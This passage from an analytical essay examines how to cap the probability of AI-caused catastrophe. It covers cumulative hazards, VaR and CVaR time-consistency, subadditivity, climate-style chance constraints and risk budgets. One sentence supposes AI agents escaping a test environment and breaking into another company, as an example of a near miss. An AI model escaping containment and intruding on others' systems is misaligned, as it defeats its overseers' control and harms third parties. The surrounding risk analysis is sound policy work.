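If the hazard is 1 per cent every year, the probability of catastrophe is 9.6 per cent after 10 years, 39.5 per cent after 50 and 63.4 per cent after 100. It passes one half in the 69th year. A hazard of 0.1 per cent a year gives 9.5 per cent after a century and 63.2 per cent after a thousand years. Keeping the total for a century to 1 per cent would require a constant hazard of about 0.01 per cent a year.

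Cumulative risk reaches these totals sooner when there are more developers. If ten developers each carry an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 63.4 per cent after ten years. A single developer with the same annual risk would take a hundred years to reach that figure, because both cases add up to a hundred developer-years.

### Hazards that fall over time

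Any constant hazard above zero makes catastrophe nearly certain in the end, because the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)ᵀ, which shrinks towards zero. If the hazard falls from year to year, the outcome depends on the sum of the hazards. Write S for h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T. Then:

1 − S ≤ P(no catastrophe by year T) ≤ e^(−S)

The left-hand side is the union bound, and the right-hand side holds because 1 − h is never more than e^(−h). If S grows without limit, e^(−S) falls to zero and catastrophe is certain in the long run. If S stays finite and no single hazard is 100 per cent, there is some chance of never having a catastrophe, because the hazards from some year onwards must add up to less than 1 and the union bound then guarantees a chance of surviving all of them.

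Four schedules that start at 1 per cent show the difference:

| Hazard in year t | Total after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63.4% | above 99.99% | 100% |
| 1%/t | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% | 100% |
| 1%/t² | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Half the previous year's | 1.98% | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.99% |

The hazards in the halving schedule add up to 2 per cent, so the total never reaches that figure. Under 1%/t the hazards have an infinite sum, but the total grows so slowly that it would take nearly 10³⁰ years to reach 50 per cent. A schedule with a finite sum can still be worse for anyone now alive. A hazard that starts at 10 per cent and halves every year gives a total of 18.7 per cent, nearly all of it within the first few years.

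A regulator could easily write a halving cap into law, but developers would soon find it very hard to show that they were meeting it. By year 21 the cap would be just under one in 100 million, the looser end of the range that Stuart Russell suggests for extinction, and nobody could check an estimate that small against experience.

### The length of the period

A cap of 0.1 per cent a month is looser than a cap of 1 per cent a year, despite the smaller figure, because it permits a risk of 1 − 0.999¹² = 1.19 per cent a year. The monthly equivalent of 1 per cent a year is about 0.084 per cent. If a regulator changed a cap of 1 per cent a year to 1 per cent a month, developers could run a risk of 11.4 per cent a year.

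Other industries set risk limits in different units. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation rule under which failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

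The aviation limit applies per flight hour, so the yearly risk it allows depends on how much people fly. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year could have a 3 in a million chance of such a failure each year, and a fleet of 10,000 such aircraft would have about a 3 per cent yearly chance of at least one. A limit on AI risk per hour of operation would likewise allow more risk per year as developers ran more copies of their models.

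Longer periods have a different drawback, since a developer with a cap of 1 per cent a decade could run the whole risk in one month. Even a cap of 1 per cent per calendar year allows some bunching, because a developer could use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January, running a risk of nearly 2 per cent within two months.

### Starting afresh each year

Suppose a planner will tolerate a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe over all future time and adopts the halving schedule. After a safe first year, the remaining hazards are 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on, which together make just under 1 per cent. Her limit is still 2 per cent, so when she looks only at the future, she has room to restart the schedule at 1 per cent. She does so, and does the same a year later.

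Every plan she adopts keeps the remaining risk below 2 per cent, but she actually runs a 1 per cent risk every year, which comes to 63.4 per cent over a century. If she restarted the schedule only once every ten years, the century's total would be 18.2 per cent.

The total risk over a decade depends on how early in each plan the risk falls. A planner who allows a 1 per cent risk over the coming ten years and spreads it evenly can renew the plan every year without exceeding 1 per cent in any decade. If each new plan puts the whole 1 per cent into its first year, the risk over a decade is 9.6 per cent.

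### Time-consistency

In mathematical terms, the planner who keeps restarting is time-inconsistent. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, trace the idea of time consistency to the mathematician Richard Bellman. A planner who chooses a policy at the first stage, before seeing how events turn out, should have no reason to change it later. They call this principle rather vague, since it does not specify how the planner should judge policies at each stage.

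Risk measures should be time-consistent: if a measure will rate one loss no worse than another tomorrow, whatever happens in between, it should rate that loss no worse today. Cheridito and Stadje (2009), in *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives*, show that VaR breaks this rule.

Two AI models can illustrate the failure. Next year's tests will go well with probability 90 per cent and badly with probability 10 per cent. For either model, good results would mean a 0.4 per cent chance of catastrophe. Bad results would mean 6 per cent for model A and 10 per cent for model B. Today's probabilities are:

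model A: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.96 per cent

model B: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.36 per cent

Next year, at the 99 per cent level, both models will have a VaR of zero if the tests go well and L, the full loss, if they go badly. But today model A has a VaR of zero and passes a 1 per cent cap, while model B has a VaR of L and fails.

Cheridito and Stadje propose a time-consistent alternative that builds VaR up from one-period steps. The planner calculates VaR for the last period in each possible state of the world, treats those figures as the losses one period earlier, and repeats the calculation back to the present.

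This repair, which calculates VaR backwards one year at a time, does not limit the total probability of an all-or-nothing catastrophe. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 per cent every year. At the start of the last year, if no catastrophe has happened, VaR at the 99 per cent level is zero because the chance of a loss is below 1 per cent. A year earlier, the planner faces a 0.9 per cent chance of losing L and otherwise a VaR of zero, so VaR is zero again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, whether the horizon is ten years or ten thousand. When the yearly hazards are known in advance, the composed VaR is zero if and only if each hazard is within the cap. A limit on composed VaR is then equivalent to a yearly cap, which allows the total probability of catastrophe to approach certainty as the years accumulate.

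CVaR, the average loss over the worst outcomes, has its own trouble with time. Boda and Filar (2006), in *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show by example that it need not be time-consistent when decisions come in several stages. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007), in *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman’s principle*, give a case small enough to check by hand. A position has six equally likely results, and after one period its holder learns which half of the tree the result will come from:

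| State after one period | Equally likely results | Worst two of the three | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | −10, 12, 14 | −10, 12 | −1 |
| Down | −20, 22, 22 | −20, 22 | −1 |

CVaR here is the average loss over the worst two-thirds of outcomes, and a position passes if its CVaR is zero or less. Tomorrow, in either state, the worst two of the three results average a gain of 1, so the position passes. Today, the worst two-thirds are four of the six possible results (−20, −10, 12 and 14), which average a loss of 1, so the position fails. The holder must therefore reject the position today, even though she knows she will accept it tomorrow in either state.

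Tomorrow's test uses two results from whichever half occurs, while today's uses three from the upper half and one from the lower, so a gain of 14 replaces a gain of 22.

Artzner and colleagues explain the failure through test probabilities, alternative weightings of the outcomes. A coherent risk measure gives the worst average loss over some set of these weightings. In the example, CVaR may raise the weight of any result from a sixth to at most a quarter. Today's worst weighting puts a quarter on each of four results, three of them in the upper half, so that half gets three-quarters of the weight. Tomorrow's worst weighting in that half splits the weight equally between −10 and 12. Pasting the two together multiplies three-quarters by one-half, which would give −10 and 12 three-eighths each, more than the quarter allowed. Artzner and colleagues prove that a measure built on one fixed set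 of weightings is time-consistent exactly when pasting never leads outside the set.

They also report a harsher result for continuous time. Under fairly general assumptions, a time-consistent measure must equal the worst possible loss if it depends only on how likely each size of loss is, as CVaR does. A planner who required that measure to be zero would have to forbid any chance of catastrophe.

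The probability of catastrophe does not have these problems. Today's probability is the average of the probabilities the planner may hold tomorrow, so if all of those are at most 1 per cent, today's is too. Boda and Filar's proposed target-percentile measure is based on the chance of reaching a fixed target, and it is also time-consistent. A planner who accepts a total risk at the start runs into trouble when she applies that same limit again each year without counting the risk already taken.

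### Whether survival should restore the allowance

There is a reasonable case for renewing the limit each year. A past risk that came to nothing harmed nobody, and no decision taken now can change it. People born in year 50 took none of the earlier risks and may not see why their allowance should be smaller than their grandparents'. Limits per flight-hour and per plant-year also renew in this way. An airliner that has flown safely for twenty years faces the same limit on its next flight as a new airliner does.

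However, a society that renews the annual limit forever accepts a near certainty of catastrophe one year at a time, which it would presumably refuse if it had to decide on all the years at once. A developer that expects the limit to be renewed also has a reason to take its risks early.

Whether a constant yearly limit makes sense depends largely on whether society could recover. An attack that kills 60 people is terrible, but society would survive it and another attack could follow. At 1 per cent a year, such attacks would happen once a century on average, and a constant yearly limit is a sensible way to control how often they happen. Extinction can happen only once, so the relevant figure is the chance that it ever happens. A limit that resets each year is hard to defend as a way to control that chance.

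Survival is also evidence that the hazard is lower than people feared. Suppose the hazard is the same every year and initially seems equally likely to be 0.1 or 5 per cent. The estimated hazard for the first year is the average, 2.55 per cent. Each safe year makes the lower figure more plausible, because a safe year is less likely if the hazard is 5 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the estimate falls to 1.95 per cent after ten safe years, 0.47 per cent after fifty and 0.13 per cent after a hundred.

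Relaxing the limit after a run of years without a catastrophe would count the evidence twice. The formula for cumulative risk gives a total of 54.5 per cent for the first century with the falling estimates, compared with 92.4 per cent if the estimate had stayed at 2.55 per cent a year. A planner who used the falling estimates to calculate the total at the start had therefore already allowed for the effect of survival on them. A lower estimate also already makes it easier for a developer to meet an unchanged yearly cap.

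Learning from survival cannot by itself keep the long-run total risk below one either. If the hazard is constant but unknown, the chance of surviving forever equals the initial probability that the hazard is exactly zero. In the example, that probability is zero.

Evidence from years without a catastrophe is even weaker for AI, because each year's systems differ from the last. A decade of safe operation by modest systems tells us little about a much more capable one. Nobody would be around to observe an extinction, so philosophers also disagree about how much we can learn from having survived. Near misses are often more informative. If AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company, a sensible estimate of the hazard might well go up, even if the year ended without a catastrophe.

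### A recurring hazard or a single transition

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six over the next century. The largest contributor is AI that is not aligned with human values, to which he gives a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe. If every century carried a risk of one in six, humanity would have a 40 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for five centuries and a 16 per cent chance of avoiding it for ten. Ord concludes that a period this dangerous can't last more than a few centuries, because people will either reduce the risk or suffer the catastrophe. He wants humanity to reach "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low.

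Ord's estimate of one in six a century for all dangers combined is equivalent to about 0.18 per cent a year. A cap of 1 per cent a year on AI alone would permit a risk of 63.4 per cent over the century, nearly four times Ord's estimate.

Some of the danger from AI might be confined to one transition, such as the years in which developers first build systems that people could not stop. If the hazard is 1 per cent a year for ten years and then zero, the cumulative risk reaches 9.6 per cent and stays there. If the hazard instead falls to 0.01 per cent a year after those ten years, each later century adds about one percentage point. Misuse looks more like a recurring hazard, since there will be new models and new attackers every year.

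A yearly cap is poorly suited to limiting the risk from a single transition. Suppose the transition carries a 5 per cent risk however long it takes. It would break a 1 per cent cap if it took one year, but would pass if the risk were spread evenly over six years, with a hazard of about 0.85 per cent a year, even though the total risk is the same. This is Galichon's method of dividing one risk into parts that each pass, applied to years instead of subsidiaries. In practice a slower transition might be safer, because developers would have longer to find and fix problems, but it would satisfy the cap even if it were not.

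The cap can also rule out the safer of two paths. Ten years at 0.5 per cent a year followed by no risk gives a total risk of 4.9 per cent, while a hundred years at 0.1 per cent a year gives 9.5 per cent. A cap of 0.2 per cent a year forbids the first path and allows the second. A developer in a hurry has an obvious motive to believe that the hazard would vanish after ten years, but the example supports haste only if there are good grounds for that belief.

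### When new information makes a limit impossible to meet

Climate economists have dealt with probability limits for years. No policy can guarantee that warming stays below 2 °C, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so a workable target needs a probability. The UN's climate negotiators have spoken of a "likely" chance of staying below the limit. *Operationalizing climate targets under learning* (Neubersch, Held and Otto, 2014) interprets "likely" as at least 66 per cent, which makes the target a chance constraint with ε at 34 per cent.

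A constraint that requires a minimum chance of success can become impossible to meet once people learn more. A planner who does not know how strongly the climate responds to emissions can average over the possibilities and find an emissions path with a 66 per cent chance of success. If research then shows that the response is strong, there may be no path left with that high a chance.

The same could happen with model A from the earlier example. Its probability of catastrophe is 0.96 per cent today, so its developer passes a 1 per cent cap and publishes the model for anyone to download. Next year there is a 10 per cent chance that tests will put the risk at 6 per cent. The developer would then be far above the cap and could not comply unless it could recall the copies or defend against their misuse. A developer that had kept the model on its own servers could switch it off.

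A fixed probability limit can also give a developer a reason to avoid testing. Suppose the developer has kept the model on its servers and, if the tests go badly, can spend $1 billion on safeguards that cut the risk from 6 to 1 per cent. Without the tests, the model passes at 0.96 per cent and the developer spends nothing. With them, the developer has a 10 per cent chance of having to buy the safeguards, an expected cost of $100 million. Testing would cut the overall risk to 0.46 per cent, but the developer gains nothing under the cap from that reduction. If it wants only to meet the cap as cheaply as possible, it will prefer not to test.

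Neubersch and colleagues describe the equivalent for climate policy, where a planner who minimises costs under a fixed probability limit can assign a negative value to future knowledge and would then refuse it if given the choice. Khabbazan, a climate researcher, also treats infeasible targets and negative values of information as known defects of this approach.

A regulator could avoid both problems by limiting only the average risk across all possible test results. The developer of model A would then always comply, since the average is 0.96 per cent. But it could keep running the model after learning that the true risk was 6 per cent, and few people would accept the excuse that the tests might have turned out better.

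Neubersch and colleagues prefer to replace the fixed limit with a trade-off called cost-risk analysis. The planner minimises the cost of cutting emissions plus β times a measure of risk, where β is the weight society gives to the risk. An earlier version of the method measured risk as the probability of crossing 2 °C. Under that version, a planner who learned that staying below 2 °C would cost too much had no reason to cut emissions at all, because further warming carried no extra penalty.

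To prevent this, they propose that if excess emissions have put the original budget out of reach, the new budget should grow only by that excess. Their measure of risk therefore rises in proportion to how far and how long the temperature exceeds the target. They choose β so that, if nobody expects to learn anything, the best plan has exactly a 66 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C. In their model, learning the truth in 2015 instead of 2075 is worth between 0.15 and 0.66 per cent of consumption every year, and can cut the expected cost of reducing emissions by about a third.

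A charge on AI risk would have some of the same advantages. Under a 1 per cent cap, a developer with a 6 per cent risk gains nothing by reducing it to 3 per cent, since it breaks the cap either way. A charge proportional to the risk would reward the reduction, and a high enough charge would make tests worth running. But a charge sets no upper limit on risk, so a developer that expected large enough profits could pay it and continue. For extinction, regulators would also have to choose a value of β without a market price or past loss to base it on.

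## What conditional value-at-risk repairs and what it leaves open

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst outcomes, is subadditive, and it rises when those outcomes get worse. Both properties would be useful to an AI regulator, but subadditivity limits the total risk only if someone adds up the developers' ratings, which no one does in a system of separate licences.

### The formula and a short proof

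When an outcome straddles the cutoff for the worst outcomes, only the part of its probability beyond the cutoff counts towards CVaR. The activity from the start loses nothing with probability 97 per cent, $5 million with probability 2 per cent and $100 million with probability 1 per cent. At the 98 per cent level, the worst 2 per cent of outcomes include the whole chance of losing $100 million and half the chance of losing $5 million, so CVaR is $52.5 million. VaR at the same level is $5 million. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn against the popular belief that CVaR is always the average of the losses above VaR, which here would be $100 million.

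Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that gives CVaR without first picking out the worst outcomes. Write E for the expected value and [t]⁺ for t if t is positive and zero otherwise. With ε = 1 − α:

CVaR(X) = the lowest value, over all numbers c, of c + E[X − c]⁺ ÷ ε

CVaR is the lowest total cost to a company that sets aside a reserve c and insures any loss beyond it at a premium of 1/ε times the expected payout. Each extra dollar of reserve cuts the premium by P(X > c) ÷ ε dollars, which is more than a dollar as long as the probability of a loss above c is greater than ε. The total cost is therefore lowest when c reaches VaR. In the example, the reserve is $5 million and the premium is 50 × 1 per cent × $95 million = $47.5 million, for a total of $52.5 million, as before.

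The 1999 paper assumes that losses vary continuously. Rockafellar and Uryasev's later article, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, also covers losses that jump from one value to another, as losses from all-or-nothing catastrophes do.

The formula makes subadditivity easy to prove. Let a be the cheapest reserve for a loss X, and b the cheapest for a loss Y. A company that bears both losses could hold a + b, which may not be its cheapest choice, so:

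CVaR(X + Y) ≤ a + b + E[X + Y − a − b]⁺ ÷ ε

≤ a + E[X − a]⁺ ÷ ε + b + E[Y − b]⁺ ÷ ε

= CVaR(X) + CVaR(Y)

The second step holds because pooling the reserves never increases the total shortfall. If X exceeds a while Y falls short of b, the unused part of b covers at least some of the excess. The proof works however the losses depend on each other, as long as their averages are finite.

Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, reach the same result by another route and explain why it matters to banks. A bank that can't calculate VaR for the whole firm commonly adds up the figures from its desks. In their example, two bonds each repay 100 with probability 95 per cent, 90 with probability 2 per cent and 70 with probability 3 per cent, and never default together. At the 95 per cent level, the separate VaRs add up to 17.8, but the VaR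 of the pair is 27.8. The separate CVaRs add up to 41.8, and the CVaR of the pair is also 27.8. A bank that adds up CVaRs may therefore hold too much capital, but the addition won't leave it with too little.

CVaR also reverses the ranking of bond portfolios that Haugh objected to. At the 95 per cent level, 100 units of a single bond have a CVaR of 3,700, compared with about 68 for the portfolio of 100 different bonds.

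### All-or-nothing losses

For a loss of L that occurs with probability p, the formula reduces to a choice between two reserves. With any reserve c between 0 and L, the cost is:

c + p(L − c) ÷ ε = pL/ε + c(1 − p/ε)

If p is below ε, each dollar of reserve adds to the cost, so the cheapest reserve is zero and CVaR is pL/ε. If p is above ε, each dollar reduces the cost, so the cheapest reserve is L and CVaR is L. If p equals ε, both give L. In one line:

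CVaR = L × min(1, p/(1 − α))

A 0.5 per cent chance of a loss L has a CVaR of 0.5L at the 99 per cent level, because catastrophes make up half of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes and the other half are harmless.

Suppose five developers each carry an independent 0.5 per cent risk of destroying the same world, which can be lost only once. At the 99 per cent level, each developer has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 0.5L. The probability that at least one causes the loss is 1 − 0.995⁵ = 2.48 per cent. This is above 1 per cent, so VaR and CVaR for the five together are both L, the highest either can be.

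The five CVaRs add up to 2.5L, and the CVaR of the combined loss is L, so subadditivity holds. It also holds when the world can be lost only once, because the harm from several failures is then no more than the sum of their separate harms.

### Charges and licences

Bank regulators require each subsidiary to hold capital equal to its own risk rating, so the group must hold the sum of those ratings. If the rating is CVaR, Galichon's method of splitting a risk among subsidiaries does not reduce that sum. An undivided 5 per cent risk of losing L has a CVaR of L at the 99 per cent level. If the risk is split among five subsidiaries, each with a 1 per cent chance of bearing the loss, each has a CVaR of L and the group must hold 5L. Splitting the risk further lowers each subsidiary's CVaR, but the sum stays at 5L. A regulator that charged AI developers in proportion to CVaR would likewise remove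 the incentive to split a risk in this way.

Suppose instead that the regulator licenses any developer whose CVaR is at most 0.5L. All five developers pass, although their combined CVaR is at its maximum. Subadditivity guarantees that the combined figure is at most 2.5L, but this bound is useless because no group of developers can lose more than L. Even two developers at the cap are enough to make the bound useless, since their CVaRs add up to L. Under VaR, the corresponding guarantee would be false, because five developers who each have a VaR of zero can have a combined VaR above zero.

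Renewing the licence every year doesn't account for the way risk accumulates across years either. A single developer at this cap would run a 39.4 per cent risk of catastrophe over a century. CVaR's inconsistency over time is a separate problem.

For all-or-nothing losses, a CVaR licence is in fact a probability cap. If the limit is kL, where k is less than 1:

L × min(1, p/ε) ≤ kL ⇔ p ≤ kε

A CVaR limit of 0.5L at the 99 per cent level means that p may be at most 0.5 per cent. The regulator could write the same rule by requiring VaR at the 99.5 per cent level to be zero. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that, in finance, VaR and CVaR at the same level describe different parts of the distribution, so a fair comparison needs different levels. In one credit portfolio they cite, CVaR at 95 per cent equals VaR at 99 per cent. A CVaR licence may look stricter than a VaR licence only because both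 use the same level.

If the limit is L, every developer passes, since CVaR never exceeds L. CVaR equals L whenever p is at least 1 − α, so at the 99 per cent level a 1 per cent risk and a 50 per cent risk have the same CVaR. A developer that pays a charge based on CVaR would save nothing by cutting its risk from 50 to 2 per cent.

Raising the level makes this worse. At the 90 per cent level, CVaR is still higher for an 8 per cent risk than for a 2 per cent risk, but at 99.9 per cent it is the same for all risks above 0.1 per cent. At a level of zero, the "worst share" covers every outcome, so CVaR equals the expected loss and rises with p over its whole range.

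### Simpler measures that also add up

CVaR is not the only measure whose sum limits the whole. The union bound does the same for probabilities. Expected losses add up exactly when the harms do, and their sum is still an upper limit if several failures together do less harm than they would separately. For the five developers:

| | VaR at 99% | CVaR at 99% | Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss |
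|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 0 | 0.5L | 0.5% | 0.005L |
| Sum for the five | 0 | 2.5L | 2.5% | 0.025L |
| All five together | L | L | 2.48% | 0.0248L |
| Is the sum an upper limit? | not always | yes | yes | yes |
| One developer, if the catastrophe were ten times as large | 0 | 5L | 0.5% | 0.05L |
| A single risk of 1%, then of 50% | 0, then L | L both times | 1%, then 50% | 0.01L, then 0.5L |

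The summed probability is the most informative figure here. It overstates the true total by about 0.02 percentage points, whereas the summed CVaR is two and a half times the group's CVaR. The group's CVaR is also not very informative, because it would still be L if each developer were slightly safer or far more dangerous.

Unlike a probability cap, CVaR accounts for severity. When the developer in the earlier example replaced a 1.1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths with a 0.9 per cent chance of a billion, VaR fell to zero. CVaR at the same level would have risen from 1,000 deaths to 900 million, so no sensible CVaR limit would reward the change.

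Expected loss also reflects that change. Whenever the chance of any loss is at most ε, the cheapest reserve is zero and CVaR equals the expected loss divided by ε. The two measures therefore rank developers in the same order when their only possible harms are catastrophes this rare.

CVaR and expected deaths can rank systems differently when the count includes ordinary harms. Suppose one system is certain to cause 100 deaths a year, and another has a one in ten million chance of causing a billion. Expected deaths are 100 for both. CVaR at the 99 per cent level is 100 for the first and 10,000 for the second. VaR at the same level is 100 for the first and zero for the second. A regulator who thinks society can absorb a steady toll more easily than a single vast disaster has a reason to prefer CVaR.

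The people who run a risk may not prefer CVaR. Sarykalin and colleagues suggest that a trader may favour VaR because he doesn't pay for extreme losses and can find another job, while the company's owner, who has to cover those losses, will probably favour CVaR. A developer with limited liability is closer to the trader, and the public is closer to the owner.

### The price of counting severity

To calculate CVaR, an analyst has to specify how bad the worst cases are. A Pareto loss with a tail index of 1/2 and a minimum of 1 has a VaR of 10,000 at the 99 per cent level, but its CVaR is infinite because its mean is infinite. If the analyst caps the loss at 1 million, CVaR is 190,000. If the cap is 100 million, CVaR is 1.99 million, while VaR is still 10,000. With a tail this heavy, CVaR mostly reflects the analyst's choice of cap.

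Sarykalin and colleagues advise against relying on CVaR without a good model of the tail. They describe simulations by Yamai and Yoshiba in which CVaR estimates were less stable than VaR estimates when losses had fat tails. For portfolios of 1,000 loans, the difference in stability grew as defaults became rarer or more correlated. Sarykalin and colleagues consider the comparison flawed because it uses the same confidence level for both measures. But a regulator of AI would have to estimate the risk of rare, correlated failures, and would have less data than 1,000 loans provide.

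VaR is also easier than CVaR to check against actual losses. If a bank's daily 99 per cent VaR is right, losses should exceed it on about one day in a hundred, and a supervisor can count those days.

Wang adds that a regulator who cannot see a company's model can still give it a reason to report VaR honestly. If the company reports c and later pays c plus 1/ε times any loss beyond c, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula implies that its expected payment is lowest when c is its true VaR. No such penalty exists for CVaR reported alone, although Wang notes that researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. For an all-or-nothing catastrophe, VaR's advantage is small because an honest report reveals only whether p is above ε, and the regulator would learn of a lie only after a catastrophe.

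### Whether the whole should always rate below the sum

The case for subadditivity rests on the idea that a merger does not create extra risk. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, question the conclusion drawn from this idea, because a merged insurer under a subadditive rule may hold less capital than its two parts did. The regulator is concerned with the uncovered loss, which is the part of the loss that exceeds the capital. If both parts lose more than their own capital in the same year, neither has any to spare for the other, and the merger increases the uncovered loss by the amount of capital it released.

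Dhaene and colleagues prove that if there is any chance of two insurers' losses both exceeding their capital, a rule under which mergers never increase the uncovered loss must require at least as much capital from the merged company as from the two separately. A subadditive rule can therefore meet that condition for such a pair only by requiring the same total capital before and after the merger.

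One of their examples uses CVaR at the 85 per cent level. The first insurer's loss is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. When that loss is 0.9 or less, the second insurer's loss is an independent amount between 0 and 0.9. When it is above 0.9, the second insurer loses the same amount.

| | Capital required | Average uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate insurers | 1.85 | 0.0056 |
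| One merged insurer | 1.80 | 0.0100 |

In the bad years, which have a 10 per cent probability, the merged company always loses more than 1.8 and so runs short. If the insurers stay separate, each holds 0.925 and survives the mildest quarter of those years. The merger saves capital because the insurers' losses are independent in normal times, but in a crisis the losses move together and the merged company needs the capital it saved.

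Capital is costly, so Dhaene and colleagues propose a milder test, the regulator's condition, under which a merger must not increase the sum of the average uncovered loss and the cost of holding capital. If each unit of capital costs 0.15 a year, the merger in the example saves 0.0075 in capital costs and adds 0.0044 of uncovered loss, so it passes. More generally, if a unit of capital costs ε, both VaR and CVaR at the 1 − ε level satisfy the condition. They minimise the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression multiplied by ε, so the cheapest amount of capital is again VaR.

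This is a defence of VaR as a way to size a buffer of money, which has little bearing on whether a catastrophe happens. Dhaene and colleagues stress that they do not use VaR there to measure risk. But their worry about mergers also applies to charges on AI developers. If the five developers merged, their combined CVaR charge would fall from 2.5L to L, even if the probability of catastrophe stayed at 2.48 per cent. The charge would fall by the same amount whether merging made them safer, by easing the race between them, or more dangerous, by removing barriers that had kept one company's failure from spreading.

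Another objection concerns size. A coherent measure doubles when a loss doubles, and Haugh notes that critics find this too lenient on concentrated risks. An investor who holds twice as many shares may face more than twice the risk, since a large holding is harder to sell in a hurry. Convex risk measures allow for this. They replace the rules on scale and subadditivity with a weaker one:

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y), for any λ between 0 and 1

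Under a convex risk measure, a weighted average of two positions never rates as riskier than the same weighted average of their separate ratings. A standard example is the entropic risk measure, ln(E[e^(θX)]) ÷ θ, where X is the loss and a larger θ (theta) means more aversion to large losses. With θ = 5/L, a 0.5 per cent chance of losing L rates 0.11L, and a 0.5 per cent chance of losing 2L rates 0.94L, more than eight times as much.

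That is a reasonable way to rate a disaster twice the size, but it removes the upper limit. If two developers share a flaw, so that both fail or neither does, and each failure causes a loss of L, their separate ratings add up to 0.22L but the pair's rating is 0.94L. Convexity, with λ set to one half, still limits the pair's rating to the average of the two ratings with each loss doubled. A regulator could therefore rate each of n developers as though its loss were n times as large and take the average, but it would need to know n.

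Adding up developers' separate CVaRs or expected losses understates the total risk when harms compound. Suppose two developers share a flaw with a 0.5 per cent chance of making both systems fail. Either failure alone would kill 10 million people, but together they would kill 100 million, because each system was supposed to help contain a failure of the other. At the 99 per cent level, the separate CVaRs are 5 million each, which sum to 10 million, but the true combined CVaR is 50 million. This doesn't contradict subadditivity, which applies to the sum of the two losses, because the joint loss here is five times that sum. Adding the expected losses also understates the total by a factor of five. Only the sum of the failure probabilities is still an upper limit, at 1 per cent against a true 0.5 per cent.

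### Combining the losses first

A regulator can avoid these problems by working out the joint harm in each possible future before applying any risk measure. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, build a general theory of measures that work in this order. They begin with a table of losses, with a row for each firm and a column for each scenario:

1. In every scenario, an aggregation function turns the firms' losses into one number for the whole system.
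2. An ordinary risk measure, such as CVaR or the expected value, then rates the spread of those numbers across scenarios.

Chen and colleagues prove that any systemic risk measure meeting their conditions must have this form. The crucial condition is consistency. A regulator that prefers one economy's pattern of losses to another's in every scenario must not rate the first economy as riskier overall.

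In the first step, the regulator has to state what it cares about. Adding up profits and losses lets one firm's gain cancel another's loss, which suits an investor who owns both firms. A regulator usually can't make the profitable firm cover the other's loss, so Chen and colleagues also consider adding up only the losses. Both methods treat one loss of 100 and ten losses of 10 as equally bad.

A more elaborate version follows losses from firm to firm. Suppose firm A owes money only to firm B, B owes money only to outsiders, and A loses 10. If A pays B 10 less than it owes, B must in turn pay outsiders 10 less, and the unpaid debts come to 20. The regulator could instead give A the 10. If it counts each unit of public money as 1.5 units of harm, the rescue costs 15, which is the cheaper course. The same loss at B would count as only 10, since it goes no further within the system. (The full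 method also rescales these figures.)

In the main version of the theory, the aggregation function is convex and proportional to scale. Together these properties mean that two firms' losses never count for more jointly than separately, which rules out compounding harm. Chen and colleagues say the two-step form still works if the regulator drops proportionality, which allows damage to grow with the square of the number of failures.

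Columbia Business School's *Unraveling Systemic Risk* quotes Moallemi as saying that the approach is not limited to money and suits any system in which the collective behaviour of many agents creates the risk. For the five AI developers, each with a 0.5 per cent risk, using CVaR at the 99 per cent level for the second step gives:

| How failures combine | Independent failures | One shared flaw makes all five fail |
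|---|---|---|
| Any failure destroys the one world (L) | L | 0.5L |
| Each failure adds a loss of L | 1.02L | 2.5L |
| Damage is L times the square of the number of failures | 1.07L | 12.5L |

Each developer's own CVaR is 0.5L in all six cases, so a licence based on it would treat them alike, and the separate ratings always sum to 2.5L. That sum is five times the combined CVaR in one case and a fifth of it in another. A shared flaw halves the combined CVaR if the first failure already causes all the damage, and multiplies it nearly twelvefold if damage grows with the square of the number of failures.

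To fill in such a table, a regulator needs to know how likely the developers are to fail together and what would happen if they did, and no developer can learn either from its own tests.

CVaR also saturates in the second step, as the L in the top row shows. Chen and colleagues' example based on deposit insurance uses the expected value in that step instead. Because the world can be lost only once, the expected value is L times the probability of at least one catastrophe, so limiting it is the same as limiting the total probability the public cares about.

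## Fixing a total first and dividing it among developers and years

A regulator can limit the total probability of catastrophe by setting a risk budget. It chooses the highest probability it will tolerate from all developers over the whole period, divides that figure among developers and years, and never lets the shares add up to more.

Suppose the tolerated total is 1 per cent over 20 years and there are five developers. Together they will operate for 100 developer-years, so an equal division gives:

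1% ÷ (5 × 20) = 0.01% per developer per year

If every developer keeps its risk at or below 0.01 per cent each year, the total risk is at most 1 per cent by the union bound, however the failures depend on one another. If each developer instead ran an independent risk of 1 per cent a year, the total over the same period would be 63.4 per cent.

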